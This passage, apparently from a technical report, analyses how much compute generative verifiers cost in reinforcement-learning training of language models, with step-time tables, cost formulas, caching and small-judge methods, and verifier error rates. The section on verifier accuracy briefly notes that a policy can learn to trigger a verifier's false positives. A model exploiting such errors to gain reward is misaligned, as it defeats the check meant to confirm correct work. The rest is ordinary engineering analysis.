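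Some of the gains in the last column rest on few questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198, so a gain of 8.1 points means 16 more correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 2.0 points, or four answers, which could be luck. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 16.7% to 28.3%, but random guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%. The cold-start Llama model scored below that, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer, and part of its gain may come from learning to give one. The gains on MMLU-Pro, 5.1 points for the smaller Qwen3 model and 3.4 for the larger, are more convincing because that benchmark has thousands of questions.

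Running RLPT before RLVR also improved results on mathematics questions. RLVR reached 27.6% on AIME 2024 and 27.7% on AIME 2025 when it started from the cold-start model, and 29.9% and 29.0% when it started from the RLPT model. RLPT alone scored 27.2% on both, nearly as much as RLVR alone, though its training data included the added mathematics questions. The chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in eight attempts also rose, from 49.8% to 53.5%, when RLPT came before RLVR. This is some evidence that the policy had not narrowed to one approach, at least in mathematics.

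Li and colleagues report that test scores follow a power law in the number of training tokens. They expect more compute to bring further gains, but we can't tell from a smooth curve through the training so far where the improvement will stop.

### The missing baseline

Li and colleagues didn't train a second copy of the cold-start model on the same documents with ordinary next-token prediction. Some of the gains could therefore come from the documents, the added mathematics questions, or extra practice at reasoning before answering, rather than from the verdicts.

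Dong and colleagues compared their byte-matching method with ordinary training on the same competition problems and solutions. Their starting model scored 51.2% on held-out questions. Reinforcement learning raised this to 56.3%, while ordinary training cut it to 10.7%. But this baseline was easy to beat, because the starting model had already learned to write long chains of thought and training on finished solutions probably undid that.

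A second experiment by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues is a better test. GPT-OSS-120B inserted thoughts into ordinary documents, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate the result. The model then went through reinforcement learning much like RLPT. It wrote a thought and a continuation, and GPT-OSS-120B gave a reward of 1 if the continuation matched the real one and 0 if it didn't. Every version of the model then received the same RLVR training on mathematics. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond.

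| Training before RLVR | Tokens | Score after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.0 |
| Plain documents | 10.5 billion | 16.5 |
| Documents with thoughts | 7.8 billion | 33.5 |
| Documents with thoughts, for longer | 10.5 billion | 34.8 |
| Documents with thoughts (7.8 billion tokens), then match verdicts | 8.7 billion | 37.9 |

Reinforcement learning on the verdicts added 4.4 points to the model that had imitated 7.8 billion tokens. The resulting model scored about 3 points higher than one that spent more tokens on imitation instead, so rewarding matches with ordinary text seems to teach something. But imitating a much stronger model's thoughts contributed about 17 points over plain documents. The comparison with further imitation also counts tokens rather than compute, which favors reinforcement learning because every prediction has to be generated and judged.

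More reinforcement learning didn't always help. The first 1,000 steps produced 3.2 points of the 4.4-point gain, and the score was lower at 3,000 steps than at 1,000. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reinforcement learning from the verdicts mostly recovered accuracy lost during imitation. The model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90.7% to 63.9% after imitation, then rose to 89.1% after reinforcement learning. On GPQA-Diamond, however, it finished 3.7 points above its starting score.

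The verifier is the largest unknown in RLPT. Li and colleagues publish its prompt but don't name the model or give its size, running cost or rate of agreement with human readers. We therefore can't tell whether their results needed a large verifier, or how many of its verdicts were wrong.

### A task in every sentence

Using ordinary text as the reference creates more tasks than any other use of generative verifiers. Li and colleagues don't use a document's first or last sentence as a target, because the first has no context before it and the last has none after it, so an article of 100 sentences can supply 98 targets. With eight rollouts for each target, that makes 784 verdicts, compared with eight for an exam question. Exam questions are also limited in number. Ma and colleagues had about 230,000 after filtering, and a few thousand long articles could supply more targets than that.

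Many of the verdicts will be wasted on sentences that every rollout predicts or that none does. Filtering out those sentences in advance with trial attempts, as Ma and colleagues did for exam questions, would take an enormous number of verdicts. Dong and colleagues used less compute to filter out the easy cases, by running a 1.5-billion-parameter model over the text and skipping the tokens it already predicted confidently. This doesn't remove the sentences that nobody could predict. *RLP* (2025) avoids verdicts on documents entirely by rewarding a chain of thought for how much it raises the probability of the real next token.

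## What does each verdict cost as training grows?

The number of verdicts in a training run is

verdicts = prompts × rollouts per prompt × passes per rollout

where a pass is one run of the verifier. Going through Ma and colleagues' 230,000 questions once, with eight rollouts each and one pass per rollout, takes 1.84 million verdicts. The total grows in proportion to the data and never levels off. But the policy also has to write every rollout and learn from it, and that cost grows at the same rate. Whether verdicts are expensive therefore depends mostly on how the cost of one verdict compares with the cost of one rollout.

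### Counting operations

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads or writes. A verifier's cost is therefore 2 × its parameters × its tokens. The policy also spends 2 operations per parameter on each token it generates. Learning from that token takes about 6 more: 2 to run the text through the model again, and 4 to work out how each parameter should change. That makes 8 in total, so the verifier adds

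overhead = (verifier parameters × verifier tokens) ÷ (4 × policy parameters × rollout tokens)

The result varies enormously with the models and the task:

| Case | Verifier and policy size | Rollout tokens | Verifier tokens | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, short verdict | Equal | 8,000 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Short response, long verdict | Equal | 500 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Large verifier, small policy | 72 billion and 7 billion | 1,000 | 500 | 129% |

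The top row resembles RLPT, which has long rollouts and one-label verdicts. The middle row could be a chatbot's reply of a few paragraphs, judged by a verifier that writes out its reasoning. The bottom row uses the model sizes from Su and colleagues' experiments with their large verifier. In that row, the verdict takes more computation than everything the policy does.

Real tasks cover an even wider range. In *RL in the Wild*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from large training runs and found that outputs averaged 9,839 tokens in mathematics but only 49 in search tasks. With models of equal size and 500 tokens per verdict, the compute overhead would be 1.3% for mathematics. For search it would be about 260%, excluding the compute the policy uses to read its prompt.

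The compute per verdict also depends on how much of the rollout the verifier reads. If a program extracts the final answer first, the compute stays the same however long the policy's reasoning is. A verifier that also checks the reasoning, like StepFun's, has to process at least as many tokens as the rollout contains, and with models of equal size the overhead can't fall below 25%.

The formula is approximate, and common training practices can raise or lower the overhead. Zhou and colleagues describe a stage between generation and training in which the system runs each rollout through the policy and a reference copy of the model. These two extra passes raise the operation count on the policy's side from 8 to 12, which cuts the verifier's overhead by a third. But a system that discards groups with identical rewards never trains on those rollouts, so they take 2 operations instead of 8, and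 the overhead on them is four times as large.

A model's advertised size can also overstate the compute it needs, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, the verifier that Meta and StepFun chose, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion. By this count, it uses less compute per token than a 7-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters, although it needs enough memory to hold all 117 billion.

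### Several calls per rollout

Extra verifier passes directly multiply the compute needed. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a generative reward model that compares two responses and picks the better one, without an answer key. In the baseline, the model compared each rollout once with the policy's own most likely response, and the reward was the probability that the rollout was better. The paper also tested two ways of ranking the rollouts. The first compares the rollouts with each other and counts wins, and the second compares each rollout with eight fixed responses, called anchors. With either method, the model can vote eight times on every comparison.

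The table shows how many calls eight rollouts require and how often the trained policy beat a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses. The policy and the reward model each had 8 billion parameters.

| How the reward is built | Calls per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison per rollout | 8 | 35.8% |
| Rollouts against each other | up to 28 | 38.7% |
| Rollouts against eight anchors | 64 | 39.4% |
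| Rollouts against each other, eight votes | up to 224 | 40.0% |
| Rollouts against eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 41.3% |

Increasing the number of calls from 8 to 28 raised the win rate by 2.9 points, and increasing it from 28 to 512 added only 2.6 more. Wang and colleagues call comparisons among the rollouts "computationally prohibitive" for large groups and present anchors as the option that needs less computation. In their main experiments, however, anchors require more calls, because eight rollouts form only 28 pairs. Anchors save calls only when there are few of them relative to the number of rollouts.

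### Why elapsed time differs

Operation counts alone don't predict training time, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. To write one token, a 7-billion-parameter model that stores each parameter in two bytes has to fetch 14 gigabytes from memory. On an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, the fetch takes about 4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.014 milliseconds. Operators therefore have the model write many texts at once, so that each fetch serves all of them.

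A model reads text much faster than it writes it, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text together but has to write new ones in sequence, since each depends on the last. A verifier that reads 1,000 tokens and writes a one-token label performs as many operations as one that reads 500 and writes 501, but it finishes far sooner. Verifiers that output only a label therefore have a larger advantage than the formula implies.

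Processors also sit idle when some texts take much longer than others and every rollout has to finish before the next stage begins. In the mathematics runs that Zhou and colleagues studied, the median output was 8,388 tokens, but one in ten exceeded 18,543 and the longest reached 32,000. Running the verifier while the last rollouts finish adds little to the elapsed time, but starting it afterward adds its full running time.

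Even a single system's speed can vary widely. In one image-understanding run by Zhou and colleagues, the training stage processed between 0.8 and 341 tokens per processor per second. The slow steps were the ones with short texts, because the processors then spent most of their time exchanging data with each other.

### Measured step times

Three groups measured how long a training step took with different rewards. Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to write chat responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained policies on writing, instruction following and decision support, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Each percentage is the increase over the row from the same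 study that has no percentage.

| Study | Source of the reward | Seconds per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Random numbers | 121.6 | – |
| | BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference | 122.4 | 0.67% |
| | Keyword and style checks | 122.4 | 0.71% |
| | Generative judge | 128.9 | 6.05% |
| | RLPR, the policy's own probability of the reference | 129.4 | 6.43% |
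| | Discriminative reward model | 131.6 | 8.28% |
| Chen and colleagues | Answer key | about 100 | – |
| | 72-billion-parameter judge | about 180 | 80% |
| | Formal proof | about 300 | 200% |
| Weng and colleagues | Rules | 313 | – |
| | Rubric judge, starting after the rollouts | 563 | 79.9% |
| | Same judge, working alongside the rollouts | 449 | 43.5% |
| | Faster judge, working alongside the rollouts | 337 | 7.7% |

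The overhead ranges from 6% to 80% for generative judges alone, and much of the difference comes from what each group's clock recorded.

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the generative judge. It ran on the provider's computers, while the step times come from the group's own eight Nvidia A800 processors. The 6.05% therefore includes the wait for the judge's replies but not the computing that produced them. Their discriminative reward model had to run on their own hardware, which probably explains why it seems to take more time than the judge even though it generates no text. The judge's bill would still be small at this scale. At the prices they quote, judging all 80,000 rollouts in a run would cost about $17, if each took one call with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens.

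The discriminative model also provides a check on the formula. It has 8 billion parameters and processes everything that a 3-billion-parameter policy generates, so the predicted overhead is 8 ÷ (4 × 3), or 67%. The measured overhead was 8.28%. Most of that gap is probably because the reward model processes a finished response all at once, while the policy has to generate it token by token.

For Chen and colleagues, the formula instead underestimates the overhead. Each of their training steps has 1,024 rollouts, eight for each of 128 questions. To save time, they had the judge score only the most common answer to each question, for a total of 128 judgments. The formula predicts 32% overhead if a judgment takes as many tokens as a rollout, but the judge added 80%. Judging all 1,024 rollouts separately at the same speed would add 640 seconds to a 100-second step.

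This test makes the judge look slower than a verifier with a reference would be, for two reasons. The judge had no answer key, so it had to work out whether each answer was right. The timing also assumes that every answer is new, but later in training many answers repeat and the system can look up the earlier judgment.

The formal proofs took longer still. One model translated the question and answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and another made up to 16 attempts at a proof. In a separate test on 500 problems, however, the 32-billion-parameter prover took only slightly longer than the judge (324 seconds against 290), even though it wrote about 5,900 tokens per response and the judge wrote 464. After adjusting for hardware, Chen and colleagues put the prover's speed at 103 tokens per second and the judge's at 6.4. The judge is a little over twice the prover's size,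 which explains only a small part of the sixteenfold difference in speed. How efficiently each system was set up probably matters more.

Weng and colleagues used a rubric judge, a language model that gives a separate verdict on each of several written criteria, and also asked it for an overall score. Waiting for all the rollouts before judging them added 250 seconds to a 313-second step. Overlapping rollout generation with judging cut the delay to 136 seconds, and switching to a faster judge cut it to 24. Both judges use about 3 billion parameters per token, so the formula gives the same compute per token for each. The faster judge must have generated fewer tokens, generated them faster, or both.

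The 7.7% overhead for the faster judge also doesn't count the judge's hardware. The main experiments used 16 Nvidia H800 processors for the policy and another 16 for the judge. A rule-based step uses 16 × 313, or 5,008 processor-seconds. If all 32 processors are reserved for the whole step, a step with the faster judge uses 32 × 337, or 10,784 processor-seconds, which is 115% more. This is an upper estimate, since several training runs shared the judge's processors. Weng and colleagues note that they compared elapsed time, not total compute.

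None of the judges in the table compared a rollout with a reference. Jiang and colleagues and Weng and colleagues used judges that scored responses against written criteria, and Chen and colleagues used one that assessed mathematical answers without an answer key. Matching a short answer to a key should take less compute, because the verifier reads two short texts and may need to write only one word. These timings may be a better guide for comparing a long response with a long reference.

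### A billion sentences

To estimate how much compute verdicts on ordinary text would take, we need the GPU time for a single call. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) measured about 0.51 seconds of H100 time per rollout for Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. Each rollout took about 4.3 calls, so one call took about 0.12 seconds.

Suppose a method like RLPT used a billion sentences with eight rollouts each. The 8 billion verdicts would take about 260,000 H100-hours, or 11 days on 1,000 H100s. At the price Plesner and colleagues recorded for using Gemma through a provider, $0.45 per thousand rollouts, the same number of calls would cost about $840,000. A large company could afford this. But a billion sentences of 25 tokens each contain only 25 billion tokens, and Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Verdicts on 36 trillion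 tokens would take hundreds of millions of H100-hours.

The estimate could be much too high or much too low. The calls behind the 0.12-second figure processed about 1,300 tokens each and could cover up to three criteria. RLPT's verifier handles far less text, so a small model might need much less processor time. A judge that reasons at length could need far more. Weng and colleagues' slower judge took 247 seconds to judge 512 rollouts on 16 processors, or 7.7 processor-seconds per rollout, although each rollout needed several calls.

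The policy would also need a lot of compute. A 4-billion-parameter policy, the size in RLPT's main experiments, needs about 256 trillion operations to write and learn from a rollout of 8,000 tokens. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 0.64 seconds, more than five times as long as the verdict. For a billion sentences, that comes to 1.4 million H100-hours for the policy. Removing the verifier would save only about 16% of the total, so it wouldn't make the project affordable. With rollouts of 1,000 tokens, the policy would need only 0.08 seconds per rollout, less than the verdict.

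Exam questions require far less compute. At 0.12 seconds each, the 1.84 million verdicts for Ma and colleagues' questions would take about 61 H100-hours. A verifier of moderate size that checks final answers after long reasoning is not "prohibitive", even over hundreds of thousands of questions. The word is fair when the verifier is much larger than the policy, writes more than the policy does, or must be called dozens of times per rollout. On web-scale text, even verdicts that each take little compute add up to an enormous total, though the rollouts may take more.

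### Comparing methods at equal compute

If one reward makes each training step take 80% longer than another, a run with the faster reward can complete 180 steps in the time the other takes to complete 100. Many comparisons of rewards give each method the same number of steps without accounting for this difference. Ma and colleagues, for example, compared their verifier with rules after 120 steps of each.

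Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, showed how misleading such a comparison can be. They studied a reward that gives separate credit to different parts of a solution. The system cuts each solution at five points and has the policy write four new endings from each cut, and a program checks their final answers. A passage gets credit if more endings succeed from the cut after it than from the cut before it. This is more informative than a single reward for the whole solution, but it requires 20 extra endings per rollout, which account for 91% of all tokens generated in training.

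The table compares this reward with ordinary GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. The differences are in percentage points of accuracy.

| What both methods get the same amount of | Accuracy compared with ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|
| Updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

With equal tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, while training with the more detailed reward made only 50. The detailed reward improved each update, but not by enough to make up for having fewer of them. Generating one new ending per cut instead of four narrowed the gap, but the detailed reward was still 6.8 points behind at equal tokens and 2.2 points behind at equal training time. These results come from a study of 1,668 training runs on six models, and Singh and colleagues wrote down the main comparisons before the runs began. They added the comparisons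 at equal updates and equal time later, but the detailed reward was behind at equal time in all twelve repetitions.

The gap is smaller for time than for tokens because the policy writes the extra endings but never trains on them. A token takes 8 operations per parameter if the policy trains on it and 2 if it doesn't. Since the policy doesn't train on 91% of the tokens, the average is 2.54, and ordinary GRPO should take 3.15 times as long for the same number of tokens. Singh and colleagues measured 0.43 hours against 0.14, a ratio of about 3.1. The close match is partly luck, since updates took 61% of ordinary GRPO's time and the formula implies 75%. But the formula seems to work better when one model does all the writing and the system generates the extra text in large batches.

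The extra compute in this study went to endings rather than to a generative verifier, but the same reasoning applies to verdicts. A reward that takes less compute allows more updates, but these help only if the policy keeps improving under that reward. Ma and colleagues' rule-based run had already levelled off, and more training with rules made Su and colleagues' policy worse on exam questions, so a generative verifier would probably keep its lead at equal compute in both cases. On competition problems, the Meta team found less than two points between the best and worst of its three verifiers, so a rule-based checker with more updates might well do better there.

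A small lead could also disappear if the method that uses less compute were better tuned. Singh and colleagues found that choosing prompts of medium difficulty raised accuracy by 0.8 points on one model and 1.7 on another at equal tokens. Ordinary GRPO came within half a point of this method when they doubled its initial learning rate, which controls the size of each update and takes no extra compute to change. StepFun reports a 2.0% advantage for its generative verifier over Math-Verify after an equal number of steps, which is not much larger than those gains.

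## How can a generative verifier be made cheaper to run?

Developers can cut a verifier's compute by calling it less often, having it generate less text, or using a smaller model. They can also run it while the policy is still generating responses, which shortens training time but doesn't reduce the number of verdicts it has to compute.

### Rules first

A rule-based checker can judge many rollouts without a language model. For example, if the policy and the reference both give "4.9 J", the checker can accept the answer using almost no compute. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that such checkers accept are correct, according to Gupta and Joshi, so a developer can usually trust an acceptance and send only the rejections to a generative verifier.

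Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, built a two-stage system of this kind. A rule-based checker called Prime Verifier goes first, and a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model judges whatever it rejects. Two larger language models rechecked 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier had rejected and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and judged all but one correct.

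The number of calls to the verifier is

calls = rollouts × (1 − share that the rules accept)

Each training step in the TinyV experiments had 128 questions with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts. If the rules accept 40% of them, the model judges only the other 614. Over 12 passes through 5,000 questions, the model would then make 288,000 calls instead of the 480,000 it would need to judge every rollout.

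Checking answers with rules first saves fewer model calls when the policy is often wrong or the rules miss correct answers, because the model must judge every answer the rules reject. In Ma and colleagues' sample of web questions, Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of the answers Gemini had accepted. If half of all rollouts were correct, rules this strict would avoid only about 11% of the calls. For predictions of the next sentence in a document, they would avoid almost none.

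TinyV added 6% to the time per training step. The table shows how many percentage points TinyV added to the trained policy's accuracy over Prime Verifier alone.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.04 | +6.43 |
| MATH | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| AMC | −1.21 | +4.82 |
| Olympiad | +0.75 | −1.04 |
| Average | +2.64 | +2.80 |

Much of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues assembled from cases where Prime Verifier rejects a correct answer. Without it, the average gains are 0.18 and 1.59 points, and the 1.59-point gain depends heavily on AMC, where a gain of 4.82 points is only four questions. Prime Verifier had also rejected correct answers to the training questions. The second stage would have fewer errors to fix on questions with simple numerical answers.

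Because the second stage can only add acceptances, the combination makes at least as many false positives as the rules alone. Gupta and Joshi mention one checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, and a model that checks only rejected answers would never catch this. They also point out that nobody has reported TinyV's false positive rate. The extra time can also exceed 6%, since a similar combination by Huang and colleagues made training take 25.7% longer.

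A method by Cai and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, needs even fewer calls. It sends only about 10% of the rules' rejections to a small verifier, or 61 per step in the example above. It uses the verdicts to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, then corrects the policy's updates to account for these errors. With real checkers, this added 1.2 to 2.8 points compared with rules alone. But the method estimates only how common the errors are, so it can't identify which unchecked answers are correct. Another group found that this kind of correction failed when the wrong rewards were correlated with the model's own mistakes.

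### Stored verdicts

Rollouts often end in the same short answer, and the verifier needs to judge each distinct answer to a question only once. If four of eight rollouts for the friction question end in "4.9 J", two in "4.9 N·m" and two in "9.8 J", the verifier judges three answers and a program copies each verdict to the matching rollouts. The program can also store the verdicts and reuse them when the question comes up again. In the TinyV experiments, each question came up 12 times with eight rollouts each time, so most of its 96 answers were probably repeats.

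In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much checking can be avoided by storing verdicts. They trained policies on puzzles with several right answers, such as finding the three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above. The puzzles came without reference answers, so the policy checked each of its own answers eight times. A program stored an answer as correct if it passed at least seven checks and as wrong if it passed four or fewer. An answer that passed five or six got its pass rate as a soft reward, and the policy checked it again the next time the puzzle came up.

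Storage cut the number of checks by 75.9% over all of training and by 96.1% in the last pass through the data. The remaining checks still took time, and training took about 23% longer than with a simpler method that rewards the most common answer and needs no checks.

Rechecking uncertain answers helps because a stored mistake affects every later rollout with the same answer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried labelling every answer correct or wrong straight away, with a cutoff midway between their two thresholds. The trained policy then scored 74.8% on cause-and-effect puzzles, compared with 93.75% when uncertain answers got further checks. This should be less of a problem for a separate verifier with a reference, since its task is easier and it doesn't change during training.

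A program can reuse a verdict only if the verifier's input is identical. This works when the input is just the question, the reference and the final answer, but not for StepFun's verifier, because its input also includes the reasoning, which differs in almost every rollout.

Long answers almost never repeat. If the policy gives each token of an answer a probability of 80%, the chance that another rollout repeats the answer exactly is 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of tokens. That is 51% for three tokens, 0.4% for a sentence of 25 tokens, and about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for a reply of 200. A program could instead reuse verdicts for texts with the same meaning, but deciding whether two texts mean the same is already the verifier's task.

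### Shorter verdicts

Xu and colleagues also trained a version of their verifier that writes an analysis before its label. The policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but training took 53.73 hours with the analysis and 18.71 hours without it. If the label-only verifier added 6% to the training time, training with rules alone would have taken about 17.7 hours, so the verifier would have added about one hour without the analysis and 36 hours with it.

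Some comparisons do need working out, like the differential equation in Ma and colleagues' example, and a verifier could reason only about those. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) built E-GRM, a generative reward model that does this. It produces five outputs for the same prompt, with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, E-GRM returns their shared answer. If not, it writes several chains of thought, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

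On a set of mathematics problems, E-GRM skipped the reasoning for 58% of prompts. This cut computation by 33%, from 23.4 trillion operations to 15.7 trillion, and average time by 35%, from 3.4 seconds to 2.2. The paper's text gives reductions of 49% and 62%, which don't match its table. The 49% is the increase in computation from using reasoning on every prompt instead of skipping it for some.

Skipping 58% of the reasoning reduces computation by only about a third, probably because the five trial outputs also take compute and the prompts that still need reasoning tend to need the most. Accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 75.2% when every prompt got reasoning. Xue and colleagues suggest that unnecessary reasoning can introduce mistakes. The accuracy figures should be treated with some caution because the paper reports exactly 78.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model, a 14-billion-parameter model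 and a separate set of 500 problems. They tested E-GRM on benchmarks for reward models, not as the reward for training another model.

For a verifier with short prompts, the token savings depend on whether the system processes the prompt once and reuses the result for all five trials. Suppose the verifier reads 300 tokens and writes 400 when it reasons, for a total of 700. With reuse, five one-token trials, plus reasoning in the 42% of cases where they disagree, use an average of 300 + 5 + 168, or 473 tokens. If the system processes the prompt again for every trial, the average is at least 1,673 tokens, more than twice as many as reasoning every time.

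One trial might be enough, because the label's probability shows how sure the verifier is. In Su and colleagues' sample of competition problems, only 9% of the soft rewards were between 0.1 and 0.9. If the verifier reasoned only about those answers, it would average 337 tokens per verdict in the same example. Neither Su and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues tested this method. It would not catch the verifier's confident mistakes, and neither would a vote among five outputs.

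### Smaller models

Su and colleagues' small verifier uses about a tenth as much compute per token as the large model used to train it. Two projects from 2026 went further by replacing a large generative judge with a small model that doesn't need to generate text.

*DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a policy to check factual claims by asking questions about them. A 32-billion-parameter judge originally supplied five of the policy's seven rewards and took up most of the processor capacity in training. In one experiment, the researchers replaced it with a classifier of about 400 million parameters. They trained eight small add-ons for the classifier, one for each kind of judgment, on the large judge's earlier verdicts. The paper describes this as a tenfold reduction because it counts the classifier eight times, but a single judgment uses only about an eightieth of the large judge's parameters.

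Training the add-ons took about 24 H100-hours. At the earlier estimate of 0.12 seconds per call, that is enough time for about 720,000 calls to a generative verifier. A small classifier may not be worth training for one short run, but 24 hours is trivial compared with the time needed to produce the 8 billion verdicts in the web-text example. The large judge also has to supply the training labels, between about 1,200 and 250,000 for each kind of judgment. These take no extra compute if they are left over from an earlier run, as they were here.

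*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With this judge as the reward, the policy's score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter generative judge, the policy scored 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The larger judge has only 4.7 times as many parameters, so much of the remaining difference in time probably comes from writing out its verdicts.

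Both projects judged text against written criteria, so they don't show how well such small models would compare an answer with a reference. If a model gives only a score, developers also have no explanation to read when a verdict looks wrong.

### Hiding the wait

Most responses can be judged while the longest ones are still being generated. In the experiments in *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), three quarters of the responses had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. The paper's training system, also called RollPacker, sends each response to the judge as soon as it is complete.

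Gao and colleagues compared this with waiting for all the responses before computing any rewards. They used an equal mix of mathematics, code and questions scored by a 7-billion-parameter judge.

| Policy size | Maximum response length | Speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 8,000 tokens | 1.48 times | 32% |
| 14 billion | 16,000 tokens | 1.35 times | 26% |
| 32 billion | 32,000 tokens | 1.18 times | 15% |

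Running the judge in parallel with other work can't explain all of this. In an ordinary training system, judging took 7% of the time on the judged questions, so overlapping it completely would make training only 1.08 times as fast. In *Laminar*, Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly found that all the work between generation and training took 7.3% of each step, and concluded that overlapping it with generation brings little benefit.

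RollPacker probably gains more for two reasons. The mix includes code, and a single test of a program can run for up to 30 seconds. RollPacker also shortens the rollout stage, so rewards make up a larger share of the remaining time. In most steps, it starts 25% more prompts than it needs and 25% more responses for each prompt, keeps the ones that finish first, and saves the slow prompts for a later step. When Gao and colleagues did this with code, rewards took up nearly 22% of training time.

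Overlapping makes a run finish sooner but leaves the number of verdicts unchanged, so a developer who pays a provider for each call saves nothing on the judge. Starting extra responses adds computation. With 25% more prompts and 25% more responses for each, RollPacker starts about 1.56 times as many responses as it keeps, and the work on the ones it stops is wasted.

Sharing processors between the policy and the judge saves hardware. Training systems often reserve some processors for the judge, but Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter judge used only about 22.6% of its processor's capacity. If a quarter of the processors were reserved for it, about 19% of the system's capacity would go unused. RollPacker instead runs both models on the same processors, using Nvidia software that lets two programs compute at the same time. Steps were up to 1.25 times as fast with this software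 as when sharing processors without it.

The two models also have to share memory. RollPacker keeps at least half of the judge's parameters in the computer's main memory and copies them to the processor layer by layer, loading the next layer while computing the current one. For responses of 32,000 tokens, this made judging up to 1.4 times as fast as waiting for each layer to finish before loading the next. Sharing is risky because the Nvidia software doesn't fully isolate the two programs, so a fault in the judge could disrupt the policy.

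Weng and colleagues used as many processors for the judge as for the policy. If their faster judge could run on the policy's processors without slowing either model, it would add 7.7% to the processor time of a rule-based step, instead of up to 115%.

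## How accurate must a cheaper verifier be?

Smaller verifiers usually make more mistakes, which can outweigh the savings because the policy may need more updates to learn the same thing, or may learn the wrong thing. According to Gupta and Joshi, the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can ruin training even if they are rare at the start.

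### How errors weaken the learning signal

Two rates describe a verifier's errors. The false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong rollouts that it accepts, and the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. With a binary reward, a correct rollout earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0, the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and below 0 the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the policy learns from the difference between these two acceptance rates, not from the overall level of the rewards.

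Gupta and Joshi give error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |

If a quarter of rollouts are correct, about 55% of the answers this language model accepts are wrong. The policy can still learn from its judgments, because a correct answer is 2.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

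A mathematical analysis by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, predicts that the policy learns at a speed proportional to J as long as J is above 0. The language model in the table would then need about 1.8 times as many updates as the rule-based checker. If so, the compute needed for a given amount of learning is proportional to

(policy compute + verifier compute) ÷ J

Suppose one verifier uses no compute and has a J of 0.5, while another has a J of 0.9. The first needs 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 units of compute, where one unit is the policy's own compute. The second needs (1 + overhead) ÷ 0.9, which is less than 2 if its overhead is below 80%. In the earlier examples, a short verdict on 8,000 tokens of reasoning had an overhead of 1.6%, so the more accurate verifier would need much less compute overall. A 72-billion-parameter verifier judging a 7-billion-parameter policy had an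 overhead of 129%, so the less accurate verifier would need less.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the signal again. If p is the share of rollouts that are correct and m = ρ⁺ + J × p is the share that the verifier accepts, then in large groups the signal shrinks to

J × √(p(1 − p) ÷ (m(1 − m)))

When a quarter of rollouts are correct, this gives 0.44 for the language model and 0.93 for the rule-based checker. At the same J, false positives therefore do more harm than false negatives when most rollouts are wrong, and less when most are right. In Rad and colleagues' experiments on code, a policy trained without verifier errors scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score fell to 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and to 14.6 when most were false positives.

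### Training with random errors

To test how much random error a policy can tolerate, researchers need a verifier that is almost always right, to which they can add mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) did this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* with short Python problems that had three tests each. The reward was the share of tests the policy's program passed. The researchers flipped some test results during training, then scored the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 90 other problems using the true results.

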